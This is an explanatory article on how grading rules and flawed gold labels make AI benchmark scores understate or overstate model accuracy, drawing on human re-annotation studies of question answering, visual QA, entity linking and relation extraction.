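# Checking benchmark scores against human re-annotation, and why gold labels can understate model accuracy

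## Gold labels, graders and the human check

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring a model's responses. Developers use benchmarks to compare models and track progress. Regulators use them too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) lists several provisions of the European Union's AI Act that depend on benchmarks, including the one for deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Most benchmarks score a model by comparing its outputs with stored answers, called gold labels. A program makes these comparisons, often thousands of them, and nobody reads most of the results.

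A score can therefore be wrong for reasons unrelated to the model. The grading program may mark a right answer wrong because its wording differs from the gold label, or the gold label may itself be wrong. Wrong answers are sometimes marked right, too. Researchers estimate how often these errors happen through human re-annotation, in which people judge a sample of the outputs or gold labels again and the researchers compare their judgments with the automatic ones. Such checks often show that models are more accurate than their scores suggest, as when experts re-graded answers to physics problems for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026). They can also show that scores are too high.

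### From question to score

The model receives a question and produces an output. A grader, which may be a simple rule or another model, compares the output with the gold label and gives a mark. The average of the marks is the model's measured accuracy.

SimpleQA is an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) includes the benchmark's full grading instructions. One example in them asks for the city where OpenAI has its headquarters, and the gold label is "San Francisco, California". A model could also answer "San Francisco" or "SF", or put the city in a sentence. Anyone reading these answers would accept them, but whether they are marked correct depends on the grader.

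The strictest common grader is exact match, which counts an output as correct only if it equals a gold label after light tidying. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a reading test built on Wikipedia passages, ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and accepts a match with any of several gold labels.

Token F1 is more forgiving. It treats the output and the gold label as bags of words and computes the share of the output's words that occur in the gold label (precision) and the share of the gold label's words that occur in the output (recall). The score is the harmonic mean of the two, which equals twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the output and label combined. "San Francisco" has two words, the gold label has three, and they share two, so the score is 4/5, or 0.8.

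| Output | Exact match | Token F1 | A careful reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, California | 1 | 1.00 | right |
| San Francisco | 0 | 0.80 | right |
| OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco | 0 | 0.40 | right |
| SF | 0 | 0.00 | right |
| San Diego, California | 0 | 0.67 | wrong |

Exact match rejects three good answers out of four. Token F1 gives the wrong city a higher score than the full sentence with the right one, so no cut-off separates right answers from wrong ones. The same problem occurs in real data. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) describes a SQuAD question about complexity theory with the gold label "NP is not equal to co-NP". The output "P is not equal to NP", which is a different claim and a wrong answer, scored 0.84. For another question, about a rise in sea level,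 the gold label was "50–140 cm", and the equivalent output "0.5–1.4 m" scored zero.

The third kind of grader is the model judge, a language model that receives the question, the gold label, the output and written instructions, and returns a verdict. SimpleQA's judge marks each output "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". Under its instructions, it should ignore typos in names and accept answers that omit what the question already implies. For example, "San Francisco" passes when the question asks for a city and the gold label is "San Francisco, California". A model judge handles paraphrase far better than a string rule, but its mistakes are harder to predict.

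Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, surveyed 3,334 conference papers on text generation and found that 46% of those from 2025 used model judges, up from less than 1% before 2023. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the judge against human judgments. Older kinds of grader are still used as well. Artificial Analysis, an independent company, describes the tests it runs on new models in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Its graders include pass-or-fail program tests for work at a computer terminal, a pattern search that picks out the chosen letter in multiple-choice exams, and a model that checks whether a free answer equals the stored one.

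### Two ways to be wrong

Set the grader's mark beside the verdict of a careful human, and every output falls into one of four cells.

| | Human: the output is correct | Human: the output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader marks it right** | correct acceptance | false acceptance |
| **Grader marks it wrong** | false rejection | correct rejection |

A false rejection is a correct output that the grader marks wrong, such as "SF" under exact match. A false acceptance is a wrong output that the grader marks right, as "San Diego, California" would be under a token F1 rule with a cut-off at 0.6.

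A bad gold label can make a grader reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. Wei and colleagues found a SimpleQA question about the year an exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but the car was there in both 2014 and 2015. The grader will reject a correct answer if the gold label lists only the other year. When the label is false, the grader also accepts any answer that repeats it.

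These error rates are easy to miscalculate by dividing by the wrong total. The false rejection rate, r, is the share of *correct* outputs that the grader rejects. The false acceptance rate, a, is the share of *wrong* outputs that it accepts. Bulian and colleagues had people compare outputs with gold labels that they failed to match exactly, and the raters judged 55% of the pairs equivalent. That figure is a share of the rejected outputs, whereas r is a share of the correct ones. Suppose exact match accepts 60 of 100 outputs, all of them correct, and 22 of the 40 it rejects (55%) are also correct. Then it has rejected 22 of the 82 correct outputs, so r is 27%.

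### What the errors do to a score

Let p be the model's true accuracy, meaning the share of its outputs that careful human judgement would accept. A grader with error rates r and a accepts outputs from two sources. Out of the correct ones, which make up a share p, it accepts all but a fraction r. Out of the wrong ones, a share 1 − p, it accepts a fraction a. Adding the two gives the measured accuracy m:

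m = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

Subtracting p from both sides gives m − p = (1 − p)a − pr. The benchmark understates the model's accuracy exactly when pr is larger than (1 − p)a, which means false rejections outnumber false acceptances.

Suppose a grader rejects 10% of correct outputs and accepts 10% of wrong ones (r = a = 0.1), and each model it grades produces 1,000 outputs. For a model with a true accuracy of 0.9, it accepts 810 of the 900 correct outputs and 10 of the 100 wrong ones, so the measured accuracy is 0.82. For a model with a true accuracy of 0.3, it accepts 270 of the 300 correct outputs and 70 of the 700 wrong ones, so the measured accuracy is 0.34. The same grader understates the strong model's accuracy by eight percentage points and overstates the weak model's by four.

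The two effects cancel at p = a/(a + r), which is 0.5 here. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same relation using terms from medical testing, where 1 − r is the judge's sensitivity and 1 − a its specificity. In their example, a lenient judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so it overstates the accuracy of every model whose true accuracy is below 75% and understates the accuracy of every model above that.

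False rejections matter more as models improve. A model that is right 90% of the time produces nine correct outputs for each wrong one, so the false acceptance rate, a, would have to be nine times the false rejection rate, r, to keep the score level. At 98% it would have to be 49 times as large. Even a perfect model scores only 1 − r, which is 90% when r = 0.1. If leaderboard scores stall near that level, grader errors may be holding them down while models still have questions left to solve. When models were poor, the same grader's errors raised their scores, if they changed them noticeably at all. Recovering the true score from a measured one requires estimates of r and a from human labels.

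### Three things to check

A sample of human judgements can test the gold labels, the grader, or the final ranking of models, but a good result on one is only weak evidence that the others are accurate.

Wei and colleagues checked the grader and the gold labels separately. They read 300 graded outputs by hand and disagreed with the grader on two. To check the gold labels, they had a person answer 1,000 of the questions without seeing them. The grader marked 56 of that person's answers wrong. The researchers reviewed all 56 and attributed 15 to grader error, 13 to the person's mistakes, and 28 to problems in the data, namely ambiguous questions, reputable sources that contradict one another, and questions with more than one right answer. The gold labels were a bigger source of error than the grader. Checking only whether each output matched its gold label would not have revealed this, because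 that comparison is only valid if the gold label is correct.

The formula can also be applied to a very strong test-taker, the person, whose measured accuracy was 94.4%. Crediting the 15 answers that the judge misread raises that to 95.9%. If all 28 answers to the faulty questions were defensible, the most generous reading, the true figure was 98.7%. These corrections can only raise the score because nobody re-read the 944 answers that the judge had accepted. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty assumes no false acceptances.

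Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up subset of SimpleQA from Google, repaired both the questions and the judge. They removed or corrected questions whose sources conflicted. To find the judge's weak spots, they had it grade the same outputs ten times, then read the outputs it graded least consistently. Approximate numbers were one recurring problem. The original instructions required answers to match the gold label to its last significant figure, so the judge marked a model wrong for putting the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 at 8,333 when the label was 8,282. Haas and colleagues added an acceptable range to each such label and told the judge to use it. On the same 1,073 questions, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model, from 56.5 to 58.4 on the benchmark's main score, which combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over those the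 model attempted.

Scores can be very inaccurate even when they rank the models correctly. The formula is equivalent to m = a + (1 − r − a)p, so if r and a are the same for every model and add up to less than 1, measured accuracy always rises with true accuracy. The grader then shrinks the gaps between models without reordering them. In the example above, a true gap of 60 points becomes a measured gap of 48.

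A grader can rank models in the wrong order when its error rates differ from one model to the next, for example because one model writes long, discursive answers that the grader handles badly. Suppose the grader accepts 10% of wrong outputs from either of two models, but rejects 15% of the first model's correct outputs and only 5% of the second's. If the first model is truly right 80% of the time and the second 75%, their measured accuracies are 70% and 74%, so the worse model gets the higher score.

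A judge's marks can be more informative for one model than for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured 1 − r − a, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose marks carry no information, on biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. The judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on the outputs of one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.09 on those of another, Gemma 3 12B. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compared how string matching and human judges ranked five systems. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, string matching put one system last with 50.7%, while human judges put it third with 70.3%. The top two systems also swapped places. On TriviaQA, a second question set, both methods ranked all five systems in the same order.

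Better graders do not always disturb the ranking. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the model judges on three of its benchmarks in August 2026, choosing the new one for its agreement with human judgement, most models moved by less than a point on the company's overall index. The largest rise was 2.7 points, and the same models stayed at the top. (The company updated the tasks of another benchmark in the same release, so the judges may not account for all of the movement.)

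### Why people, and how far to trust them

For most of these tasks, "correct" means what a competent and careful person would accept, so human judgement is the best available measure of correctness. Using another model as the reference is cheaper, but that model may repeat the errors it should find. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested this on BLiMP, which pairs acceptable English sentences with unacceptable ones. A panel of language models flagged 1.7% of the pairs, although 5.5% were faulty. The models nearly always agreed with the stored label, which makes them look accurate on a benchmark where most labels are right. None of the seven automatic validators was more useful than a single human judge.

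People make mistakes too. Wei and colleagues attributed 13 errors to their human test-taker, such as giving only the year when the question asked for month and year, or misreading the source they had cited. In Bulian and colleagues' study, two randomly chosen raters of the same pair of answers agreed 92% of the time. People agree less on looser questions. When Yang and colleagues had pairs of researchers answer four yes-or-no questions about the same papers, the pairs agreed 80% to 92% of the time, depending on the question.

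Errors by the human judges limit what a human check can detect. If the judges misjudge 2% of outputs, a flawless grader will appear wrong on 2% of them, and a single round of judging cannot distinguish it from a grader that really errs at about that rate. Yang and colleagues had a third person settle each disagreement. Lee and colleagues include the same requirement in their method as an assumption, counting human verdicts as the truth only once people agree or have resolved their differences by a procedure fixed in advance.

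## Correct answers in different words: question answering re-judged by people

Researchers have long known that string-matching rules reject correct answers. In a 2000 paper on one of the first large question-answering contests, Ellen Voorhees and Dawn Tice wrote that it was "quite difficult to determine automatically" whether a change of wording makes an answer wrong. Bulian and colleagues, who quote them, add that the field made surprisingly little progress on the problem over the next two decades. Most researchers kept using exact match and token F1. People had to read the answers to find out how many correct ones those rules rejected.

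### EfficientQA and the trouble with ambiguous questions

EfficientQA was a 2020 competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, for systems that answer questions within a fixed memory limit. Its questions were real Google searches, collected in the same way as those in the Natural Questions dataset, and each had up to five gold labels. The leaderboard ranked systems by exact match. The organisers also sent the leading systems' answers to human raters, and Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021) report the results in *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition*.

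Three raters judged each answer. Each rater worked out what the question meant, searching the web if necessary, and noted whether it was ambiguous. The rater then called the answer "definitely correct", "possibly correct" (right on some reading of the question) or "definitely incorrect". The organisers used the judgement that at least two raters shared.

Every system scored higher when people judged its answers. Microsoft's entry scored 54.0% by exact match, 65.8% counting only the answers rated "definitely correct", and 78.1% counting the "possibly correct" ones too. Facebook's entry was a tenth of a point behind by exact match but scored higher on both human measures, at 67.4% and 79.9%. Among systems under 500 megabytes, an entry from University College London and Facebook beat one from the Korean company Naver by exact match, 33.4% to 32.1%, but the raters' judgments put Naver ahead,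 42.2% to 39.4%.

Microsoft's two human scores are 12 points apart, and most of the gap comes from questions with more than one reading. The raters agreed 85.7% of the time on whether an answer was definitely correct, but only 61.3% of the time on whether a question was ambiguous (a Cohen's kappa of 22.6, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement). The question "who has the most superbowl rings", for example, could be about a person, a player or a team. All three raters found it ambiguous, and they split three ways on "Pittsburgh Steelers", the right answer if the question is about teams. Two of the three called "Tom Brady" definitely correct, although two coaches have more rings. Because raters disagree in this way, the true accuracy p in the formula above is less well defined than the notation suggests.

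Ambiguity affected the ranking much less. Min and colleagues re-scored the systems on the 51.5% of questions that had clear gold labels and no rater had called ambiguous. The top three systems then scored between 78% and 83% on the strict standard, and the only change in the order was that second and third place swapped.

They also read a sample of 50 questions on which the raters had found an unmatched answer definitely correct. In 60% of them, the answer meant the same as the label, as "about 930 BCE" does for "around 930 BCE". Another 20% referred ambiguously to a person or event, 14% had an answer more or less specific than the label, and 6% were open-ended. Only 2% had a wrong label. In a matching sample of "possibly correct" answers, the share with the same meaning fell to 22%, and 18% of the questions had answers that depended on when the question was asked. A few of the answers in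 this second sample were wrong but had support from a reputable source. For example, Wikipedia falsely called Fort Hood the most populous US military installation in the world, and a team of human trivia players gave the same wrong answer.

### Twelve systems on 301 questions

The gap was far larger for language models, which often answer in sentences, than for the EfficientQA systems, which gave short answers. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) tested twelve systems on 301 questions drawn at random from the 3,610 in the test set of NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions in which the system gets no passage to read. Ten systems looked up passages in Wikipedia and took a short answer from what they found. The other two were OpenAI's InstructGPT answering from memory, with no examples (zero-shot) and with 64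 example questions and answers in the prompt (few-shot). Together the twelve produced 1,490 distinct question-answer pairs.

Two annotators judged every pair and could use a search engine. They did not know which system had given an answer or whether it was a gold label. They disagreed on 202 pairs (13.6%), mostly where the question was ambiguous, asked for a list or depended on the date, such as one about the corporate tax rate in Great Britain. A third annotator judged those 202, and the majority judgment was used. Kamalloo and colleagues then added the accepted answers to the gold labels and scored all twelve systems again.

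| System | Exact match | People | Correct answers that exact match rejected (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMDR2 | 53.2% | 73.1% | 27% |
| R2-D2 | 52.8% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% | 22% |
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9% | 75.8% | 55% |
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6% | 71.4% | 82% |

The last column follows from the formula for measured accuracy. The enlarged gold set still contains every original label, so by this standard exact match never accepts a wrong answer. The false acceptance rate is therefore zero, and the formula reduces to m = p(1 − r). For the zero-shot row, r = 1 − 0.126/0.714, or 0.82. People accepted 215 of the 301 answers and exact match accepted 38 of those, so it marked 177 correct answers as errors. For EMDR2, the leader under exact match, it rejected 60 of the 220 answers that people accepted.

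Exact match had false rejection rates ranging from 22% to 82% across systems, so it ranked them poorly. When people judged the answers, few-shot InstructGPT moved from second-last place to first, zero-shot InstructGPT rose from last to a tie for fourth, and EviGen dropped from third to eighth. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.23 between the exact match and human rankings. It was slightly higher for token F1, at 0.37. The new first place is less certain than the overall change in ranking, though, because few-shot InstructGPT beat EMDR2 by only eight questions out of 301, and another random sample could easily reverse that.

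The two InstructGPT rows come from the same model, so they are the best evidence on why long answers score poorly. The 64 examples improved the model by 21 points under exact match but only 4 under human judgement. Most of the apparent gain was in format, because the model learned from the examples to reply as briefly as the gold labels, which in this data set are never longer than about five words. Exact match marks an answer wrong for a single extra word, and a model that answers in sentences adds several. A system that copies phrases from Wikipedia has this problem much less often, because the people who wrote the gold labels also copied phrases from Wikipedia.

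### What exact match threw away

Kamalloo and colleagues sorted the 493 distinct answers that people had accepted and exact match had not.

| Reason for the mismatch | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning in other words | 50.3% | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar" |
| Question with many right answers | 20.6% | The United States Postal Service as an example of a government monopoly, missing from the gold labels |
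| Different level of detail | 15.0% | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" for the addition of the 50th star to the US flag |
| Ambiguous question or wrong gold label | about 14% | "K'iche" stored as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, where the answer is "Mestizos" |

The group with the same meaning is a mixture. Small additions or omissions, such as "ordinary citizens" for "citizens", account for 11.4% of all the rejected answers. Answers that contain the exact label inside an explanation, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" for "1995", account for 10.1%, and variant names for 9.3%. Some of the rest is punctuation: "s block" failed against "s-block". Numbers cause trouble of their own, as when one answer has "about 3.99 degrees" and the other "3.97 degrees". (Equivalent mathematical expressions are a harder version of the same problem, which belongs with the science exams.)

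A longer gold list would catch many of these, and so would a looser pattern. Kamalloo and colleagues tested patterns on 444 questions from a 2002 contest whose gold labels are regular expressions, which are search patterns that allow for variants. Human judgement raised the scores of seven modern systems by 9.9 points on average, compared with 24 points on NQ-Open. The patterns also ranked the seven systems as people did, except that the two InstructGPT conditions changed places. So patterns remove a good part of the error, but somebody has to write one for each question. The comparison with the contest's original winner is weaker, because annotators re-judged only the modern systems' answers. The winner's score of 88.1% was higher than every modern system's until re-judging put InstructGPT two to three points ahead.

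### Could the human scores be too high?

The NQ-Open study is similarly one-sided. Kamalloo and colleagues added accepted answers to the gold set but describe no step that removed the gold labels their annotators rejected. A system that repeated a false label, such as "K'iche", therefore still got credit for it, and no score could go down.

This inflates all the human scores somewhat, but it helps the systems with the most exact matches most, so it cannot explain the rise of the language model. If one exact match in ten were wrong, EMDR2 would lose 16 answers (about five points) and zero-shot InstructGPT only four (about one point). Few-shot InstructGPT would lose ten, and its lead over EMDR2 would grow from eight questions to 14. The study's code release, *OpenQA-eval*, includes the human verdict on every generated answer, so anyone can run the stricter calculation. EfficientQA avoided this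 problem because its raters judged matching and non-matching answers alike. Its human scores could therefore have been lower than the automatic ones, but none were.

A second worry is that the annotators were authors of the paper and knew what it was meant to test. Hiding the systems' names helps, but probably not completely, because zero-shot InstructGPT tended to write long statements, which are easy to tell apart from a two-word extract. The annotators were also generous in places, treating "1524" and "the 16th century" as equivalent, which many examiners would not. Such choices can matter: in EfficientQA, strict and lenient readings of the same answers differed by 12 points. Neither worry comes close to explaining a gap of 59 points.

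### Graders that accept invented detail

Reading every answer is slow, so researchers wanted a program that would judge answers as people do. Bulian and colleagues first defined what the program should look for, which they call answer equivalence. An output can replace the gold label if, for the question asked, it keeps all the relevant information in the label and adds nothing misleading or excessively superfluous. The relation is asymmetric, because an output can add information to the label but cannot leave out relevant information. "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" can replace the label "HIV/AIDS" as a cause of immunodeficiency, but "rain" cannot replace "infrequent rain" in a question about the climate of Southern California.

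They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on 9,090 human ratings of such pairs. The classifier, called BEM (for BERT matching), reads the question, the gold label and the output and predicts whether a rater would call the two answers equivalent. It agreed with the raters on 89.7% of new pairs, compared with 76.0% for token F1, or 82.9% with the best cut-off. BEM's system-level scores were also closer to the human scores than exact match was. For XLNet, one of the strongest systems of its day on SQuAD, exact match gave 88.6%, BEM 96.0% and people 96.7%. For the much weaker BiDAF, the figures were 71.6%, 84.6% and 83.3%. BEM therefore scored the weak system slightly too high and the strong one slightly too low, as the formula predicts for a grader with errors in both directions.

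All those systems copied their answers from a passage, so BEM's training data contained no invented facts. Bulian and colleagues tested BEM on answers that a model had written itself and warned that it generally accepts added detail, such as a middle name or a more precise date, whether or not the detail is true.

Kamalloo and colleagues tested this with BEM and two model judges, InstructGPT and GPT-4. All three accepted most of the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected. BEM still rejected 217, InstructGPT 149 and GPT-4 137. They did worst on questions with many right answers and questions with faulty gold labels. Their rankings of the question-answering systems were much closer to the human ranking than exact match's was.

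The automatic judges had trouble rejecting wrong answers. People had rejected 86 of the zero-shot answers, and 47 of those contained claims that no source supported. Of these 47, the InstructGPT judge accepted 30, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9.

| Grader | Score for zero-shot InstructGPT (people: 71.4%) | False acceptance rate, at least | False rejection rate, at least | Kendall's tau with people, all systems |
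|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEM | 63.5% | 21% | 20% | 0.70 |
| InstructGPT | 77.1% | 35% | 6% | 0.75 |
| GPT-4 | 68.8% | 10% | 8% | 0.79 |

The two middle columns are calculated from the published counts. The InstructGPT judge accepted 232 of the 301 zero-shot answers. At least 30 of these were wrong, which is 35% of the 86 wrong answers. At most 202 were therefore right, so the judge must have rejected at least 13 of the 215 correct answers. It made few false rejections and many false acceptances, and it ranked zero-shot InstructGPT first, nine points above the few-shot version that people preferred. The judge was the same model that had written the answers. An error that led it to invent a detail may well have led it to approve that detail too, though the study does not test this.

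BEM accepted 18 unsupported answers but rejected more than twice as many good ones, so its score for the same system is eight points too low. The total alone would make BEM look only too strict, when it was also too lenient. GPT-4 was the best of the three but still made odd errors, such as rejecting "Jermaine Jackson" as the singer alongside Michael Jackson on "Somebody's Watching Me", although that answer matched a gold label word for word.

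Even a "wrong" verdict from people can be debatable. The paper's example of a plausible false answer is "Jack Nicholson" for "who won the oscar for best actor in 1975?", which it counts as false because Nicholson won in 1976. But the 1976 ceremony honoured films from 1975, and many film fans would date the award by the film. If some of the 86 rejections are of this kind, the judges that accepted those answers wrongly accepted fewer than the table suggests.

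Kamalloo and colleagues concluded that there was no substitute for human evaluation of long answers, based on the graders available in 2023. *Towards Robust QA Evaluation via Open LLMs* (Kamalloo, Upadhyay and Lin, 2024) qualified that conclusion. It reported that freely available models with as few as 750 million parameters could follow human judgement about as well as the GPT-3 and GPT-4 models.

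### Short answers in 2025 and 2026

Better judges are available, but some benchmarks still use string-matching rules and mark correct answers wrong. In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied visual question answering, where a model answers questions about an image. They collected about 37,000 answers marked wrong, from six models on six benchmarks. In one case, a model was asked to name the airline of a jet in a photograph. It answered "Air France", but the benchmark marked this wrong because the gold label was "Airfrance". On ST-VQA, which tests the reading of text in photographs, 47.7% of the answers marked wrong for the open model InternVL3 were acceptable. Crediting them raises its score from 84.3% to 91.8%.

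The 47.7% comes mostly from the judgments of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which classified each answer as acceptable or not without access to the image. People reviewed 570 of the errors, spread over all the models and benchmarks. They agreed with 97.6% of the judge's "acceptable" verdicts, and the judge found 95.5% of the answers they accepted. If those rates hold for InternVL3 on ST-VQA, the corrected share is 0.477 × 0.976/0.955, or about 49%, so the judge's mistakes barely change the total. The judge's inputs are a larger limitation. It received only rejected answers, so the correction can only raise a score, as in the NQ-Open study. Without the image, it also could not detect a gold label that misdescribes the picture.

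"Nearly half of the errors" also sounds worse than it is, because InternVL3 made few errors. The correct answers marked wrong were 8% of all its correct answers, a tenth of the rate for zero-shot InstructGPT. As a model improves, it makes fewer real mistakes, so wrongly rejected answers make up a larger share of its counted errors. On DocVQA, a test on scanned documents, 77.8% of GPT-5.4's errors were acceptable answers, but that was only seven of nine errors in a sample of 200 questions.

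The correction depends heavily on the type of answer. The judge accepted 39% of the rejected answers that combined several items and 36% of those that read out text, compared with 21% for numbers, dates and yes-or-no answers. The correction changed the ranking of the four open models on only two benchmarks, each time by swapping two adjacent models. But the corrections were larger than many of the gaps between adjacent models, so a lead of a point or two on these benchmarks may reflect only a tidier way of answering.

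The wording of the prompt can produce the same effect. Ye and colleagues asked one open model, Qwen2.5-VL, the same questions with seven harmless variations in the instructions, and its accuracy on the benchmark TextVQA ranged from 25.8% to 89.2%. Accuracy was lowest with the phrasings that made its answers wordy. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), annotators judged one model's answers to 50 questions from each data set, with each question asked in 12 different ways. Their verdicts changed little from one phrasing to the next and closely matched those of a model judge. Much of a model's apparent sensitivity to prompts may therefore come from how the grader handles differences in answer format.

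A much larger human check gave similar results to the older ones. For *CulturalRiddles*, Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected riddles in 51 languages and tested 28 model configurations on them. Each riddle has one short stored answer. For example, the answer to "The black party", a riddle from Luxembourg, is "CSV", the initials of the Christian Social People's Party. Native speakers labelled 68,067 distinct answers, which settled 59% of the 170,520 responses. Rules and two model judges that the team had validated against people scored most of the rest. Exact match marked many valid answers wrong and changed the ranking of the models, as it had on NQ-Open three years earlier.

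Where model judges have replaced string rules, the debate is now about what the judge should count as correct. In SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues instruct the judge to grade only the part of the output that answers the question and ignore the rest unless it contradicts the gold label. One answer that the earlier judge had trouble grading named the right governor of Assam and then added the dates of his whole term. It passes under the new instructions. So would a right name followed by an invented biography, which Bulian and colleagues' definition would exclude as misleading. The new instructions make grading more consistent and are reasonable for a test of recall, but they leave invented detail unmeasured, so a high score does not show that the rest of the output is true.

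To keep models from getting credit for guessing, Haas and colleagues also count an output as "not attempted" if it lists several candidates without settling on one, even if the right answer is on the list. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean counterpart of the benchmark, found that a judge with the original SimpleQA instructions too often labeled wrong answers "not attempted". On one model's outputs, it agreed with human experts on this distinction only 75% of the time. This mistake doesn't change the share of correct answers over all questions, but it inflates the model's accuracy on the questions it attempted, which is one of the two measures combined in SimpleQA's main score.

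Current model judges can still be slightly too generous. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tests models on little-known facts, GPT-5.6 Sol graded the answers of four leading models, and three graduate annotators then re-judged those answers. The annotators agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol on 90% to 93% of the answers and ranked the models in the same order, but its scores were higher than theirs for all four models, by 1.4 points on average. The gap was widest, at 2.0 points, for GPT-5.6 Sol's own answers, though with four models and differences this small, that could be chance.

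## Incomplete gold lists in information extraction and search

Most of the questions discussed so far have one answer, and graders rejected correct outputs mainly because their wording differed from the gold label. In other tasks, a system must find everything of a certain kind, such as every side effect mentioned in a medical report or every web passage that answers a query. The gold label is a list that annotators compile by reading, and they overlook items or stop once they have found enough. If a system finds a valid item that they left out, the grader counts it as an error. A more tolerant matching rule does not help, because the list contains nothing for the item to match.

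*Revisiting Relation Extraction in the era of Large Language Models* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2023) gives an example from ADE, a data set of drug side effects. One sentence mentions "clozapine-induced agranulocytosis or granulocytopenia", two blood disorders, but the gold list links clozapine only to the second. OpenAI's GPT-3 linked it to the first and lost credit.

Graders for these tasks compare the system's list of outputs with the gold list. Precision, recall and F1 work as they do in token F1, but count whole list items instead of words. Researchers call an output that is not on the gold list a false positive, and a gold item that the system did not produce a false negative. These names assume that the gold list is complete. If a "false positive" is actually valid, the grader has made a false rejection.

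Missing gold labels make precision look too low. They can make recall look either too low or too high, because valid items that both the annotators and the system missed do not count against the system.

### Verifying entity links

An entity linker finds the names in a text and connects each to an entry in a reference work, usually Wikipedia. The standard grader counts a link as correct only if the marked words and the chosen entry both match the gold label exactly. But people can reasonably differ on both. In "Iowa beat Ohio State on Saturday", one annotator might link "Iowa" to the university and another to its football team.

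In *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth*, Ding, Botzer and Weninger (2021) had people check finished links between names and entries instead of labeling documents from scratch. An annotator who labels from scratch reads a document, decides which words are names and looks up an entry for each. If the annotator skips a name, the data doesn't record the omission. In posthoc verification, the annotator only decides whether a given link is right, so several different links can pass if all are defensible.

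The study covered eight widely used data sets and two linkers, E2E and REL, and treated the gold labels as if they came from a third system. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, clicked on each highlighted name and looked at its Wikipedia entry. They then accepted the link, replaced it with a better one or removed it. They could not add names the system had missed. One worker judged each task, and Ding and colleagues kept only the work of people who passed a control task. The researchers collected about 167,000 judgements for $6,520.

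They also redefined precision and recall. Let N be the set of links from one source on one data set, V the links in N that workers accepted, and U the accepted links from all three sources. Posthoc precision is |V|/|N| and posthoc recall is |V|/|U|. U is more complete than the gold list, but it still omits any name that both linkers and the original annotators missed, so posthoc recall may be too high.

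Both linkers scored far higher than under exact matching, and workers often accepted their links at a higher rate than the gold labels. This was true even on the data set that E2E had learned from, though the margin there was small. (The exact rates need some caution. The paper's table of accepted links implies that over 99% passed, while its text gives rates of around 90% for many data sets.)

Omissions were a bigger problem than wrong labels. Depending on the data set, 10% to 70% of the entities that workers verified were missing from the gold labels. ACE2004's gold labels had the highest pass rate of the eight data sets, at 96.4%, but that rate covers only the stored labels, and nearly 65% of the verified links were missing. The gold labels contained 257 links, whereas E2E made 1,355 in the same collection.

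Workers may have accepted links because people tend to accept what they are shown, which psychologists call the default effect. Accepting a link is also less work than looking for a better one. The agreement between workers does not rule this out. Where all three sources produced the same link, three workers judged it separately, and two or more rejected it in less than 5% of cases. But if each worker had accepted 90% of links at random, two or more would still have rejected the link in only about 3% of cases.

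Ding and colleagues discuss the default effect. They also acknowledge that they used one group of crowd workers to dispute the work of a similar group, and reply that they aimed to show how much the result depends on how people are asked. That reply concedes much of the objection, and the study's design is a better defense. Workers judged gold links and system links in the same interface and under random assignment, so a habit of accepting links would raise all the pass rates together. That habit could make the systems' precision look too high, but it would not by itself put the systems ahead of the gold labels. It could also inflate the number of missing entities, because workers may have accepted links on phrases that the original annotators had left out on purpose.

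### Relations that annotators left out

Relation extraction identifies how the things named in a text are connected, for example which drug caused which symptom or who works for which organisation. Wadhwa and colleagues tested GPT-3 on ADE and on CoNLL, a set of news sentences, with 12 worked examples in the prompt. On a third set, from the *New York Times*, they used Flan-T5, a smaller model they had trained on the data.

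Wadhwa and colleagues then sent every apparent error to crowd workers. For a false positive, workers decided whether the relation could reasonably be derived from the text. For a false negative, they decided whether the gold relation followed from the relations the model had produced. Three workers judged each case, and all three had to agree to overturn an error. Agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two judges) of 0.83.

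| Data set and model | "False positives" that were valid | "False negatives" that the model had in fact found |
|---|---|---|
| ADE, GPT-3 | 108 of 209 (51.67%) | 136 of 417 (32.61%) |
| CoNLL, GPT-3 | 92 of 183 (50.27%) | 56 of 152 (36.8%) |
| *New York Times*, Flan-T5 | 36.9% | 22.97% |

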